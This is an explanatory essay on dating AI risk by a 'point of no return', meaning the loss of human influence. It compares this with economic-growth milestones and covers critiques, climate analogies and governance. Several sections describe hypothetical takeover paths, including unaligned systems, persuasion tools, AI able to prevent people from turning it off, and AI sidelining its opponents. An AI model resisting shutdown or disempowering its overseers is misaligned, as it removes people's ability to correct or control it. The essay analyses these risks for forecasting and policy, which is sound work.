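# The point of no return for AI risk: dating the danger by the loss of human influence

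## The proposal and the milestones it replaces

People who think advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe usually want to know how much time is left, and to forecast that they need to choose an event to predict. In 2020 the common choices were the arrival of an AI system with some stated level of ability, a jump in world economic growth, and an AI takeover, meaning the day AI systems hold political power. Daniel Kokotajlo, then doing research at the Center on Long-Term Risk, proposed using the point of no return, after which the people working to reduce the risk can no longer do much about it. That point could come years before any AI holds power.

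He made the case in two posts. *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (22 October 2020) stated the idea, and *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (29 December 2020) used it to argue against the economic measures that forecasters were using.

Kokotajlo made the argument in the context of career advice. He did not dispute that someone who expects dangerous AI soon has a reason to avoid plans that take a long time to produce results, but he objected to using the date of an AI takeover as the deadline. Suppose that AI systems take power in 2040, but that nobody could have stopped them after 2034. A student who finishes a doctorate in AI safety in 2036 would be done four years before the takeover but two years too late to help prevent it. Kokotajlo allowed that people might lose influence gradually over several years, and that the loss may already have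 begun. In a later edit to *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, he also narrowed the claim. A forecast about AI should concern only the points of no return that AI causes, while someone deciding whether to go to graduate school should also consider nuclear war, pandemics and anything else that might cause one sooner.

The danger Kokotajlo had in mind comes mostly from failures of alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A capable unaligned system may be very hard to correct. He gave three hypothetical examples, without probabilities, of how people could lose their chance to prevent this danger while they still ran everything. In the first, a developer keeps a superhuman system locked up because nobody knows how to align it, but rivals will soon build and release their own. In the second, narrow AI products, none of them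 very capable, make so much money that politicians will not restrain them. In the third, persuasion tools damage public judgement so badly that nobody can get governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously.

Kokotajlo's proposal also bears on an older claim about alignment, the no-retries premise. Engineers normally learn from failures, such as a bridge collapse, and build a better version next time. According to the premise, developers could not do this with alignment, because a serious failure in a system strong enough to disempower humanity would leave nobody able to try again. They would have to succeed on the first critical try, the first occasion on which they could not correct a failure afterwards. The premise and Kokotajlo's date both concern irreversibility, but the premise is about a failure of alignment in a particular system, while his date depends on what a group of people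 can still do.

### Ord's time of action

Kokotajlo thought his point was obvious and credited the philosopher Toby Ord with having seen it. Ord had made it in a March 2020 interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), while explaining his estimate of a one-in-six chance that humanity fails to get through this century with its potential intact. Climate change makes that estimate hard to define, because people could make a collapse unavoidable in this century that only happens in a later one. Ord therefore dated the catastrophe to "the time of action", when someone could still do something about it, rather than to when the damage arrives.

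Passport applications work the same way. If a traveller has a flight on 1 August and the passport office takes six weeks, she has to plan around the application deadline of 20 June rather than the flight date. If she misses that deadline, she has already lost the holiday on 21 June, although nothing visible has happened and the flight is still 41 days away.

Ord's example was an asteroid. The critical moment is the last one at which people could have launched a mission to deflect it or begun to stockpile enough food to survive the impact. By his definition, the existential catastrophe happens at that moment, even if the asteroid hasn't hit yet and everyone is still alive.

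The asteroid example makes the idea look somewhat more precise than it is. An asteroid's orbit and a rocket's flight time determine the last launch date, and two astronomers who disagree about it can check each other's calculations. Nobody can calculate a date for AI politics this way. Kokotajlo's date also depends on a particular group (his phrase was "we AI risk reducers") and the means that group has. A critic objected in the comments on *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* that the date is therefore not an independent fact about the world, and Kokotajlo agreed. Ord's point that the last chance to act comes before the harm, and sometimes long before, still holds.

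### Milestones built on economic growth

The measures Kokotajlo criticised in December 2020 are all based on gross world product (GWP), the total yearly output of the world economy. Output that grows by a fraction *g* each year doubles after ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. At the usual rate of about 3%, output doubles in a little over 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

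Ajeya Cotra's milestone is transformative AI. She worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted to know when the AI it worried about might arrive. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview about her draft report on that question, she described transformative AI as software with as much impact on the world as the industrial or agricultural revolution. She made this measurable by requiring economic growth ten times as fast as today's. The economy now doubles about every 25 years, so it would have to double every two and a half, or grow roughly 32% a year.

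Cotra's definition, as Kokotajlo quoted it in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, refers to the tenfold acceleration that the software would cause if people used it everywhere it would be profitable. Her date is therefore when the software first exists, and the boom may come later, or never if governments forbid the software. Kokotajlo thought this was much better than waiting for the first year in which GWP doubles. He was right, because the definition excludes the delay between inventing the software and using it. But it doesn't address another problem, that the skills needed to transform an economy may differ from the skills that would make people lose their influence.

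Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, was instead asking how much warning the world would get. This is the question of takeoff speed, or how fast AI goes from modestly useful to far beyond human ability. Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, had sorted takeoffs by how long they take. A fast one lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. But AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, pointed out that people seldom specify what would count as a takeoff having occurred, and these durations are not much use without a defined start and finish.

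By Christiano's test, takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year doubling. He expected this because merely very powerful AI should precede incredibly powerful AI, probably by years. If some future system can push growth to 100% a year, an earlier and weaker one should have pushed it to perhaps 50%, and everybody would have noticed. He also treated output as an indicator of AI's other large effects, such as military advantage. A takeoff that is slow by this test could still be over in less than a decade, which is moderate on Bostrom's scale.

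*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* treats this test as a common definition and points to a question based on it on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The post also contains the good objection that AI could improve gradually for years while it makes up only a small part of the economy, and then dominate output quite suddenly. The GWP figures would then show a fast takeoff even though the technology had progressed slowly.

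David Roodman, also at Open Philanthropy, built a growth model that had less to do with AI than either of these. He wanted to know whether we can learn anything about the future from the shape of economic history. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) uses estimates of GWP from 10,000 BCE, when four million people lived on about $400 a year each ($1.6 billion in total, in 1990 dollars), to 2019 ($73.6 trillion). Steady percentage growth fits that record badly, because the growth rate tended to rise as the economy got bigger.

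In the simplest version of such a model, the growth rate rises with a power of output *Y*:

(1/*Y*) · d*Y*/d*t* = *aY*^*b*, with *a* and *b* above zero.

The solution is *Y*(*t*) = [*ab*(*T* − *t*)]^(−1/*b*), so output goes to infinity as the time *t* approaches the date *T*. If *b* is zero, the growth rate is constant, the curve is an ordinary exponential, and no such date exists. Roodman added random shocks to represent plagues, wars and inventions, then fitted the resulting model to the historical series. He found a median date of 2047 for the explosion, with a 95% range of 16 years either side.

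Roodman said plainly that his model's projection of infinite output was impossible. He recalled that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had fitted a similar curve to world population in 1960 and had projected that it would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date apparently chosen as a joke. Population growth peaked in 1968 and has since halved. Roodman also tested his model by fitting it to the data before a given year and checking how unusual the next figure was. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of what the model predicted from earlier data, and growth since 1990 has been slower than it predicts. The fit is therefore impressive over twelve thousand years but rather poor over the last two hundred, the period a forecaster would care about most.

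The fitted equation doesn't include AI, but its date became an AI milestone because others reasoned that only AI could plausibly drive such growth. Kokotajlo calculated that a median of 2047 for the growth explosion would put transformative AI at about 2037, but added that Roodman would probably agree that nobody should forecast AI this way.

### Why people used them, and what Kokotajlo objected to

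Economic growth has advantages as a yardstick. Statistical offices measure it, the record is long, and people who disagree about how AI works can still agree on whether the economy doubled. Forecasters can also draw conclusions from current growth figures. Kokotajlo listed several such arguments he had heard. One was that transformative AI is very unlikely because growth has stagnated for about a century. Another was that anyone who gives transformative AI a 50% chance by 2032 must also give close to a 50% chance to 8% yearly growth by 2025, since progress tends to be continuous. A third was that transformative AI must be at least five years away, because otherwise AI would already be adding visibly to world output.

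All of these treat ordinary growth as reassuring. The December post's central point is that growth is much less reassuring if people could lose their influence while GWP still grows at 3%. Kokotajlo argued that the point of no return could come years before growth accelerates, years after, or anywhere in between, partly because a new capability may take longer to affect world output than to shut people out of important decisions. He called this a "strong opinion, lightly held". In a later review of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he went further and wrote that most of the risk from AI lies in scenarios where the point of no return comes first. He also reported that he had discussed this with Christiano, who was not convinced and still expected growth to accelerate first.

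Some of this criticism applies more to how people use the milestones than to the milestones themselves. Christiano wanted to know whether there would be a visible run-up, and Roodman wanted to know whether history accelerates. Neither was trying to date the last chance to act, which is Kokotajlo's question. It is a mistake to plan a career or a law around a date that answers one of their questions as though it answered his.

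### What forecasters date now

Later work has moved from measuring economic output towards measuring AI capability, partly for reasons similar to Kokotajlo's. In a report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson considered timing takeoff by the rise in economic growth, for instance from 5% to 30% a year, but noted that AI could improve explosively while bottlenecks held GDP back. He instead measured the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from switching and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. The median time in his simulations was about three years.

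Davidson acknowledged that such a framework can yield a date for 30% growth or for the automation of 30% of research and development, but not for AI that is superhuman at persuasion or deception. Kokotajlo's third example is entirely about persuasion. Davidson did offer a rough outer limit. He thought that by the time AI could replace all human cognitive work, there would very likely be AI able to disempower humanity permanently if it wanted to. His model has no variable for whether people had lost the ability to prevent that some years earlier.

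Forecasters in 2026 mostly predict when AI will gain capabilities of this sort. Some forecast an automated coder, a system that can take over the programming work at an AI company. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and practised forecasters, asks about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that outdoes a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Growth milestones are also still in use. Roodman (2026) is a technical paper setting out the model he described in 2020, so its median of 2047 is not a new estimate.

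Each of these gives a date for a state of the technology or the economy, not for a point of no return. To get from there to Kokotajlo's date, a forecaster also needs to estimate whether people lose the power to change course before or after the milestone, and by how long. People might still have years to do useful work after a company builds an automated coder, if the company has it under good control and the country has a working regulator. But money and politics could also have taken away their power to change course while programmers were still writing most of the code.

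## What counts as a point of no return, and for whom

Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover* gives two definitions of the point of no return that don't quite match. At the start, it is the day "we AI risk reducers" lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly. Near the end, it is the date when those people have significantly less influence over the future than they used to. If a campaigner's chance of getting an AI law passed drops from 60% to 30%, she has much less influence than she used to but can still do a great deal, so she has passed the point only under the later definition.

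Nobody can date the point of no return without first settling whose influence counts, what those people could do with it, and how much of it they would have to lose. Kokotajlo answered the first question only loosely and left the other two open.

### Davis's falling ball

Zack M. Davis challenged Kokotajlo on this in the comments under *The date of AI Takeover*. Davis accepted that the time to prevent an outcome comes before the outcome. But he argued that the point of no return belongs to the model a planner uses to decide what to do, and that Kokotajlo wrote as if it existed in the world for forecasters to discover. He called this the mind projection fallacy, the mistake of treating a feature of one's own thinking as a feature of the world.

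Davis's example was a 1 kg ball falling towards the ground. When it becomes too late to stop the ball depends on what is used to stop it. Suppose it is a net, which breaks if the ball arrives with too much momentum (mass times velocity). Davis stated the net's limit as a force, but gravity's force on the ball stays constant during the fall while its momentum grows. Ignoring air resistance, the ball gains 9.8 kg·m/s of momentum every second, so a net that can hold 49 kg·m/s fails after 5 seconds, and a net twice as strong fails after 10. A ball dropped from 200 metres lands after about 6.4 seconds. With the weaker net, the point of no return comes about 1.4 seconds before impact, while the stronger net can stop the ball at any point in the fall.

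Davis wrote that it would be odd to use the point of no return to decide how strong a net to buy, because the point depends on the net. Similarly, an organisation can't determine the date before deciding whether to hire lobbyists or fund research, because the date depends partly on that decision.

Kokotajlo agreed and said he had never thought otherwise. He had meant the point to be relative to a "we", a group or even one person that has some influence now but might later have drastically less. But Davis expected influence in real settings to be too complicated for anyone to single out one event as the moment when everything went wrong, and he thought such an event, if it existed, would be surprising and need explaining. He argued that someone as pessimistic as Kokotajlo should think most of the loss has already happened. In his view, people lost some of their chance when OpenAI was founded,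 some in 1960 when the mathematician Norbert Wiener didn't drop everything to work on alignment, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection.

Kokotajlo replied that he counted from the influence people hold now. They may have had much more five years ago, but the point of no return comes when what little they have left "mostly dries up". This answers the objection about the ancient Greeks, but it creates a problem that becomes clear once there are numbers to work with.

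Another commenter pointed out that if "could" is read too broadly, there is no point of no return, because somebody could always type in the source code of a safe superintelligence, even though nobody knows what that code is. The actions that count therefore have to be ones the group could realistically find and carry out. What the group can find depends on what it knows, which supports Davis's view that the point of no return is part of a planner's model.

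By the end of the thread, Davis doubted that anyone in it disagreed on substance. He still wanted the post to say openly that its single date was a toy model, and Kokotajlo was willing to add this if he revised the post. Davis was right about the wording, but a quantity such as the latest time to leave for a train can depend on a planner's means and still be worth estimating.

### A formal version

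Neither of them wrote down a formula, so what follows is a reconstruction from Kokotajlo's answers. Choose a group, and let *A*(*t*) be the set of plans it could realistically carry out from time *t* onwards. Its influence at that time is

*I*(*t*) = max over *a* in *A*(*t*) of P(good outcome | *a*) − P(good outcome | the group does nothing after *t*).

A group's influence at time *t*, *I*(*t*), is the chance of a good outcome if the group follows its best available plan, minus the chance if it does nothing. The point of no return is the earliest time from which *I*(*t*) stays at or below *k* · *I*(0), where *I*(0) is the group's influence today and *k* is a fraction that somebody has to choose.

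The numbers below are invented. In this example, a group's best plan would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 70% if the group started today, and would achieve less the longer it waited.

| Year | Chance with the best plan | Chance without action | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

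Assume that influence falls in a straight line between these years and doesn't recover later. If *k* is one half, the threshold is 0.10. Influence is 0.12 at year 2 and falls by 0.07 over the next two years, so it takes about 0.6 years to lose 0.02 and reach the threshold, at about year 2.6. If *k* is one tenth, the threshold is 0.02 and the point comes at year 5.5. A student who starts a four-year degree today would graduate between the two dates.

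The choice of *k* matters much less when the loss is sudden. If influence stayed at 0.20 until year 4 and then fell to 0.01 within six months, the two thresholds would give dates only ten or eleven weeks apart. Davis's worry about arbitrary dates is therefore strongest where no single event is irreversible and people lose influence slowly, as in Kokotajlo's example of persuasion tools that damage public judgement. It is weaker if a rival developer releases an unaligned system that nobody can recall.

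The drawback of counting from the present is that the baseline moves. Someone who applies the one-half rule in year 2 starts from an influence of 0.12, so her threshold is 0.06, and she gets a date of about year 3.7 instead of 2.6. If she applies it again in year 4, she gets 5.25. A group that keeps measuring from the present will always have its point of no return ahead of it, however little influence it has left. That suits a planner, who can do nothing about influence she has already lost. But a forecaster needs to state a base year, or her forecasts will seem to get later just because time has passed.

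The formula also has a flaw, because influence falls to zero both when the group can no longer help and when somebody has solved the problem. Suppose that by year 6 researchers have worked out alignment so thoroughly that the chance of a good outcome is 0.98 without further action and 0.99 with it. The group's influence is then 0.01, the same as in the table, so the formula would give a point of no return even though the future is very likely to be good. The obvious fix is to require also that the chance of catastrophe be high even under the best plan, say above 10%. That chance is 49% in year 6 of the table but only 1% in this example, so the example would no longer count as a point of no return. Somebody would have to choose the 10% threshold as well.

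The word "stays" matters too, because influence can go up, for example when researchers learn more about how AI systems work or an election replaces a government. If a group's influence dropped to 0.08 for a year under a hostile minister and then went back to 0.15, the drop wouldn't count as a point of no return under the one-half rule. So nobody can be certain at the time that the point has passed, because that depends on what happens in later years.

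Forecasts can also do without a threshold. *Timelines to what?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that people forecast how the most important decisions about AI will be spread over the years, then weight each period by how much difference their own work could make in it. The post's example is a master's degree in public policy that takes up 2027 and 2028 and makes the student 40% more effective in each later year through 2036. It uses a rough estimate from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who put 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. On those weights, the student gives up at most 15 points of importance by studying and gains 40% of the 45 points in 2029–2036, or 18, so the degree is worth taking.

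The author then triples the weight of the years before 2029, partly because few people are working on the problem yet, and divides the weight of the years after 2036 by three. After rescaling, 44% of the weight falls before 2029 and 43% between 2029 and 2036. The student would now give up as much as 44 points to gain about 17, and so should skip the degree. The multipliers decide this result, and the author admits they could be totally wrong.

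A planner can reason the same way from the invented table. The group loses 0.08 of its 0.20 with a two-year delay and 0.15 with a four-year delay, and a planner who has those figures doesn't need to know when the point of no return is. A single date leaves out most of this information, but it is still a useful summary, especially for comparison with forecasts of economic growth or AI capability, which also come as dates.

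### The same phrase in climate science

Climate researchers have defined the point of no return precisely enough to calculate it. In *The point of no return for climate action*, Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018) worked out how late governments could start cutting emissions and still keep warming in 2100 below a chosen limit. The answer depends on that limit, the policy governments adopt once they start, and the probability of success they require.

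Aengenheyster and colleagues built a simplified climate model with random variation and fitted it to the results of many larger models. In their scenarios, emissions grow by 1% a year until governments act, and then the share of renewable energy rises steadily until emissions reach zero. They ran the model many times for each policy and counted how often warming stayed below the limit. They then kept delaying the policy's starting year until the success rate fell below the required level. The resulting dates vary a great deal with the inputs.

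| Warming limit | Policy once governments start | Required chance of success | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | Renewable share rises 2 points a year | 67% | 2035 |
| 2 °C | Renewable share rises 5 points a year | 67% | 2045 |
| 2 °C | Emissions stop at once | 67% | 2051 |
| 2 °C | 2 points a year, plus large-scale carbon removal later in the century | 67% | 2042 |
| 2 °C | 2 points a year | 95% | 2022 |
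| 1.5 °C | 2 points a year | 67% | 2018 |

The rows all use the same physics but differ in what people want, what they are prepared to do and how much risk they will accept. These differences move the date by more than a decade in either direction. The researchers also altered the model's physical parameters by 10%, one at a time. The most sensitive one shifted the date by up to eight years, and the others they listed shifted it by four at most. Davis's point about the net therefore holds even in a field with good measurements and well-understood equations.

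This definition is based on the chance of success, whereas Kokotajlo's is based on the group's influence. "No return" here means only that the odds have become worse than somebody was willing to accept. In the invented table, a government that required a 90% chance of a good outcome would already have passed its point of no return in year 0, when its influence was at its highest. A government that required only 50% would never pass it, although by year 6 it could do almost nothing. In the climate model, a government that raises its renewable share by 2 points a year from 2040, five years after its point of no return, still has a 47% chance of staying below 2 °C.

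The climate version suits an authority that has decided how much risk it will tolerate and wants a deadline for its policy. It could badly mislead someone who wants to know whether her work is still worth doing, since she might give up while she could still make a large difference. Anyone who announces a point of no return for AI should therefore say whether they mean that the odds are now unacceptable or that nothing we do matters any more, because the two call for very different responses.

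An older definition from climate science looks more like a fact about the world. *Target atmospheric CO2* (2008) defines a point of no return as a climate state beyond which some consequence is inevitable even if people reduce the forces that warm the planet. The paper distinguishes this from a tipping level, the amount of warming influence that would produce the consequence if it lasted long enough. Because oceans and ice sheets respond slowly, people can exceed the tipping level for a while and still return below it in time to avoid the consequence. Dangerous conditions in AI might likewise do no permanent harm if they end soon enough. But even this definition refers to a particular kind of intervention, reducing warming influences, and the paper says that such points are inherently difficult to define.

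Climate researchers Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) argue in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* that the tipping-point framing oversimplifies complex natural and human systems and conveys urgency without giving people a useful basis for action. This criticism also applies quite well to a bare warning that AI will soon pass a point of no return. It applies less well to a deadline tied to a stated policy, because that tells a government what to start and by when.

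### Whose influence

In 2020 the risk reducers Kokotajlo referred to worked mostly through research, persuasion and grants. A government can also inspect, license, tax and forbid. Humanity as a whole could in principle do anything a person or state can do.

The same events can therefore take away one group's influence but not another's, so showing that risk reducers have run out of options doesn't show that humanity has. In Kokotajlo's example of AI products too profitable for politicians to restrain, campaigners whose only plan was to persuade those politicians have lost nearly all their influence. The politicians have lost very little, because they could still pass a law restraining the products if they wanted to. In his example of the locked-up superhuman system, the developer can't stop its rivals by itself, but governments with authority over all of them perhaps could.

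Official definitions of losing control over AI tend to use a very broad "we" without discussion. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), a paper that applies safety engineering methods to AI, quotes two of them. In the International AI Safety Report's scenario, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, "with no clear path to regaining control". This would put the point of no return late, since one person with working control would be enough to postpone it. It would also exclude Kokotajlo's persuasion example, in which the tools may do exactly what the political factions using them want. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The loss doesn't have to be permanent, so a model that nobody could shut down for a weekend would seem to qualify.

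*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is closer to Kokotajlo's idea. The paper scores effective human influence from 0 to 1, and a low score describes only one moment. Permanent disempowerment also requires that people have no realistic means of regaining their influence, though they might still be numerous and prosperous. The word "stays" in the formal version above adds the same requirement. The paper leaves open how influence is distributed among people and says that deciding which forms of influence matter is partly a value judgement. A score of 0.5 could describe a world where everybody has some influence or one where a few hundred executives and officials hold all the influence that humans have.

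*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people don't simply have or lack control, and examines human control at different scales, starting with an individual's control over her own life. A worker could lose most of her say over her career to AI systems while her government kept as much power over AI as before. The paper focuses more on what people can't do than on what AI systems can do, the same change of emphasis Kokotajlo wanted.

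Defining "we" very broadly or very narrowly makes its point of no return less useful. If "we" means all of humanity, "everyone stops building dangerous AI tomorrow" is in some sense always an available plan, even though eight billion people have no way to adopt it together. Humanity's influence then looks enormous until AI systems can resist, so its point of no return falls at about the time of the takeover. A small institute, on the other hand, can lose its influence because a donor leaves or because a government has hired a larger team to do the same work, and neither is much evidence about the fate of the world.

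For policy questions, the most useful "we" is probably a group that can make a decision and carry it out, such as one government or several with a working agreement. For the career choices Kokotajlo was writing about, it is the person choosing and whoever she would work with. These groups could easily reach their points of no return years apart, so a forecast for one shouldn't be presented as a forecast for the other.

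### Hard and soft points of no return

Gabriel Alfour, who writes about AI policy, divided the idea differently in a 2025 essay. His hard point of no return comes when AI systems can prevent people from turning them off. His soft point comes when people could still turn them off but won't, because the systems are too entangled with the economy, the military, relations between states or even people's romantic lives. He thinks the soft point will quite likely come first, that it is about as hard to recover from, and that people who worry about AI don't take it seriously enough.

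In the formal version, the hard point removes "switch it off" from everybody's list of available plans, while the soft point leaves it there. A government that could give the order but prefers not to has lost no influence, because influence depends on the best plan available, not on the plan the government will choose. Campaigners who can act only by changing that government's mind may have lost almost all of their influence. So the soft point is a point of no return only for people who need somebody else to act. That can include governments, if each would switch off its systems only when its rivals did the same.

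A reader of the essay objected that political will comes and goes, and asked how its absence could mark a point of no return. He could imagine voters electing an anti-AI government after AI had wrecked the job market, or a leader such as Xi Jinping deciding that the most advanced systems had to be stopped. Alfour replied that he had expressed himself badly. He meant a situation where interests tied to AI have captured so much of public life that hardly any independent will to govern remains, not merely one where nobody currently wants to regulate.

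That answer requires a way to tell a captured government from an uninterested one. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) separates technical control, which is whether people can monitor, constrain or stop a system, from institutional control. Institutional control requires identifiable people with the information, authority, independence and time to decide that those technical means should be used. It is much easier to check than political will. If a regulator has lost interest but still has its staff and legal powers, a new minister can revive it in months. If the country has abolished the regulator and the experts have left, renewed political interest won't be enough.

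*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a threshold for this kind of decay. Past it, institutions can no longer rebuild human expertise through their normal processes, because they could not justify the large, lasting investment required while AI systems do the work better. The threshold has no fixed date because it depends on how fast AI improves, how much the institutions have delegated and where the lost expertise used to be. The paper leaves locating it in any real system to future research. Whether the investment is justified is also a judgement that people could revise in an emergency, as they do in wartime.

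So the objection succeeds against a soft point that consists only of missing will, and it is weaker where the institutions themselves have gone. But Alfour could have given a better reply than he did. A temporary loss of will can cause a permanent loss of influence if it lasts until the hard point arrives. Suppose AI systems can resist being switched off from 2034, and governments lose the will to act in 2030 and recover it in 2035. By then they can no longer switch the systems off, so their last real chance was in 2030. If they had recovered the will in 2033, they would have had a year to act, and its loss in 2030 would have been only a temporary setback. Nobody in 2030 could know whether the will to act would return in time.

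## Why influence could be lost before economic growth accelerates

Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that economic growth is a poor guide to the point of no return, which he thought would probably come before growth accelerated. He told a commenter that by faster growth he meant a yearly rise in gross world product noticeably above the usual level, say 9% or more. At 9%, the economy doubles in about eight years.

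Admitting how little we know is enough to support the claim that economic growth is a poor guide to when people will lose influence. To say whether that loss comes before growth accelerates, we also have to know how long AI takes to change an economy and how long it takes to shut people out of important decisions.

### Two dates and two lags

Kokotajlo thought that if growth accelerated in the next twenty years, AI would almost certainly be the reason, because he couldn't see what else would cause it. Space mining, fusion power and 3D printing seemed unlikely to speed up growth. Robots might, but mainly because AI had got better at vision, movement and following instructions. He therefore expected growth to accelerate some time after AI gained the relevant abilities. He compared using growth figures to predict AI with using global temperatures to predict how much fossil fuel people will burn.

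If AI causes people to lose their influence, that also happens some time after AI gains certain abilities. They may be different abilities, since a system that is superb at political strategy might be no use in a warehouse. Each date is therefore a sum:

date of lost influence = arrival of the abilities that cause it + political lag

date of faster growth = arrival of the abilities that cause it + economic lag

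Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI that could transform the economy arrives in year 4, and companies need five years to turn it into products and get people using them. Growth then accelerates in year 9. If AI that could end human influence arrives in year 6 and does so within a year, people lose their influence in year 7. That is two years before growth accelerates, even though the economically useful abilities arrived first.

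Nobody knows these dates so precisely. Suppose instead that year 7 and year 9 are only the averages of two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of three years, so that each date has about a two-thirds chance of falling within three years of its average. The gap between the dates then also follows a bell curve. Its average is two years and its standard deviation is

√(3² + 3² − 2 · *r* · 3 · 3),

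where *r* is the correlation between the dates. If the dates are independent, *r* is zero, the standard deviation is 4.24 years, and influence goes first with a probability of 68%. But general progress in AI would probably bring both dates forward together. If *r* is 0.8, the standard deviation of the gap shrinks to 1.9 years and the probability rises to 85%.

| Average date of lost influence | Average date of faster growth | Correlation | Chance that influence goes first | Chance that the dates are over three years apart |
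|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 7 | Year 9 | 0 | 68% | 53% |
| Year 7 | Year 9 | 0.8 | 85% | 30% |
| Year 8 | Year 8 | 0 | 50% | 48% |
| Year 8 | Year 8 | 0.8 | 50% | 11% |
| Year 7 | Year 5 | 0 | 32% | 53% |
| Year 7 | Year 5 | 0.8 | 15% | 30% |

If the average date is year 8 for both the loss of influence and the acceleration of growth, the chance that influence is lost first is 50%, however correlated the two dates are. But if the dates are independent, they are more than three years apart almost half the time. Someone who waited for growth to accelerate before acting could easily be years late, or could panic years early.

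Kokotajlo wrote that "variance and uncertainty are on my side", and that anyone who expects the two dates to fall together has the burden of proof. This is right, though the burden is lighter if the dates are closely correlated. But uncertainty doesn't support the claim that influence will be lost first. In the example with averages of year 7 and year 9, doubling both standard deviations to six years cuts the probability that influence is lost first from 68% to 59%, and more uncertainty would bring it closer to 50%. Which date is likely to come first depends entirely on the averages, which depend on when the abilities arrive and how long the lags are.

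### Whether the abilities arrive together

Kokotajlo also sketched a "fork argument" that growth is a bad guide to when people lose their influence, however AI develops. If the strategically important skills are so closely related that AI gets them all at about the same time, it goes quickly from doing nothing important to doing everything. People lose their influence, and growth accelerates shortly afterwards, too late to warn anybody. If the skills arrive separately, the ones that speed up the economy could come before or after the ones that take away people's influence, so growth is still unreliable.

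But AI could also improve at everything together and do it slowly. The fork leaves out this possibility because it doesn't separate whether skills arrive together from whether they arrive fast. In Kokotajlo's description of skills arriving together, AI goes through a stage when it can do everything "but badly and expensively". His argument works only if that stage is short. If it lasted five years, companies could spend that time selling bad, expensive AI to anyone who found it worth the price, and the price would probably be falling. World growth could rise noticeably before any system was good enough to take away human influence.

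In a 2021 exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, Christiano predicted that AI would gradually become more useful in each field until its output matched that of people. He thought it would then take about a year, rather than weeks, to double its impact.

Christiano also argues that if someone can raise the money to train a system that could take over the world, someone else could have spent half as much six months earlier on a system that would only transform it, and made enormous profits in the meantime. Yudkowsky replied that valuable inventions often have no such forerunner. For example, nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used most of the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

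The Bitcoin example shows that a forerunner isn't guaranteed, though products in many industries did improve in small steps. The bigger problem with the investment argument is that a six-month lead is too short. A company could make extraordinary profits for half a year without raising GWP much, and the statistics for that year would come out after it was over. To give useful warning, the weaker systems would have to come years ahead.

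### Why the political lag might be short

Kokotajlo's best-known reason for expecting a short political lag is the price of AI. New abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems, which get cheaper as computing costs fall and researchers find more efficient methods. To speed up the world economy, AI would probably have to take over a great many jobs, and employers won't switch until it costs less than their workers. But a political faction might need only one very smart system directing it behind the scenes, and could perhaps afford to run it at $1 million a day.

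A system that costs $1 million a day to run costs 10,000 times as much as a worker who earns $100 a day. If the price falls tenfold each year, it will match the worker's wage in four years, or in two if it falls a hundredfold each year. A faction that can pay $1 million a day can use the system from the start.

Kokotajlo may be right about prices, but he assumes that one brilliant adviser is enough. Politicians with clever advisers still lose elections. Some businesses would also pay $1 million a day for a system that designed much better chips or medicines, and these products could raise output across the economy before AI was cheap enough to replace ordinary workers.

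He also thought economic growth involves more physical work than politics. Companies have to design new products and robots, test them, build factories to make them, and get customers to use them. They often compete with older firms that have already paid for their factories and are protected by high barriers to entry. He guessed that these obstacles could delay the effect on GWP by several years. A political or military takeover might require less of this work, and an unaligned AI might not need a takeover if it could sideline the people trying to stop it.

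Governments could deliberately lengthen the economic lag. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, rival superpowers are in a sort of cold war and keep most of their best AI research off the market, even though it could accelerate GWP. But a government that forbade sales would have to find other money to pay for the research. Christiano expected investment in AI to reach trillions of dollars, largely because investors hoped for profits.

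Another of his examples is that dozens of actors can already cause an existential catastrophe, while nobody can make the world economy grow much faster. Destroying things is often easier than building them. However, for decades several governments have been able to fight a large nuclear war, and none has. So the example shows that a dangerous ability can come early, but it is also evidence that a catastrophe may not follow for a long time, and with luck never will.

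Kokotajlo's scenario about research tools seems stronger, because it doesn't require politics to move quickly. In it, AI companies use their systems to speed up research, including research on better AI. By the time the early tools have spread widely enough to lift world growth above 3%, researchers have built a series of better ones. At least one of those can cause a point of no return very soon after it appears.

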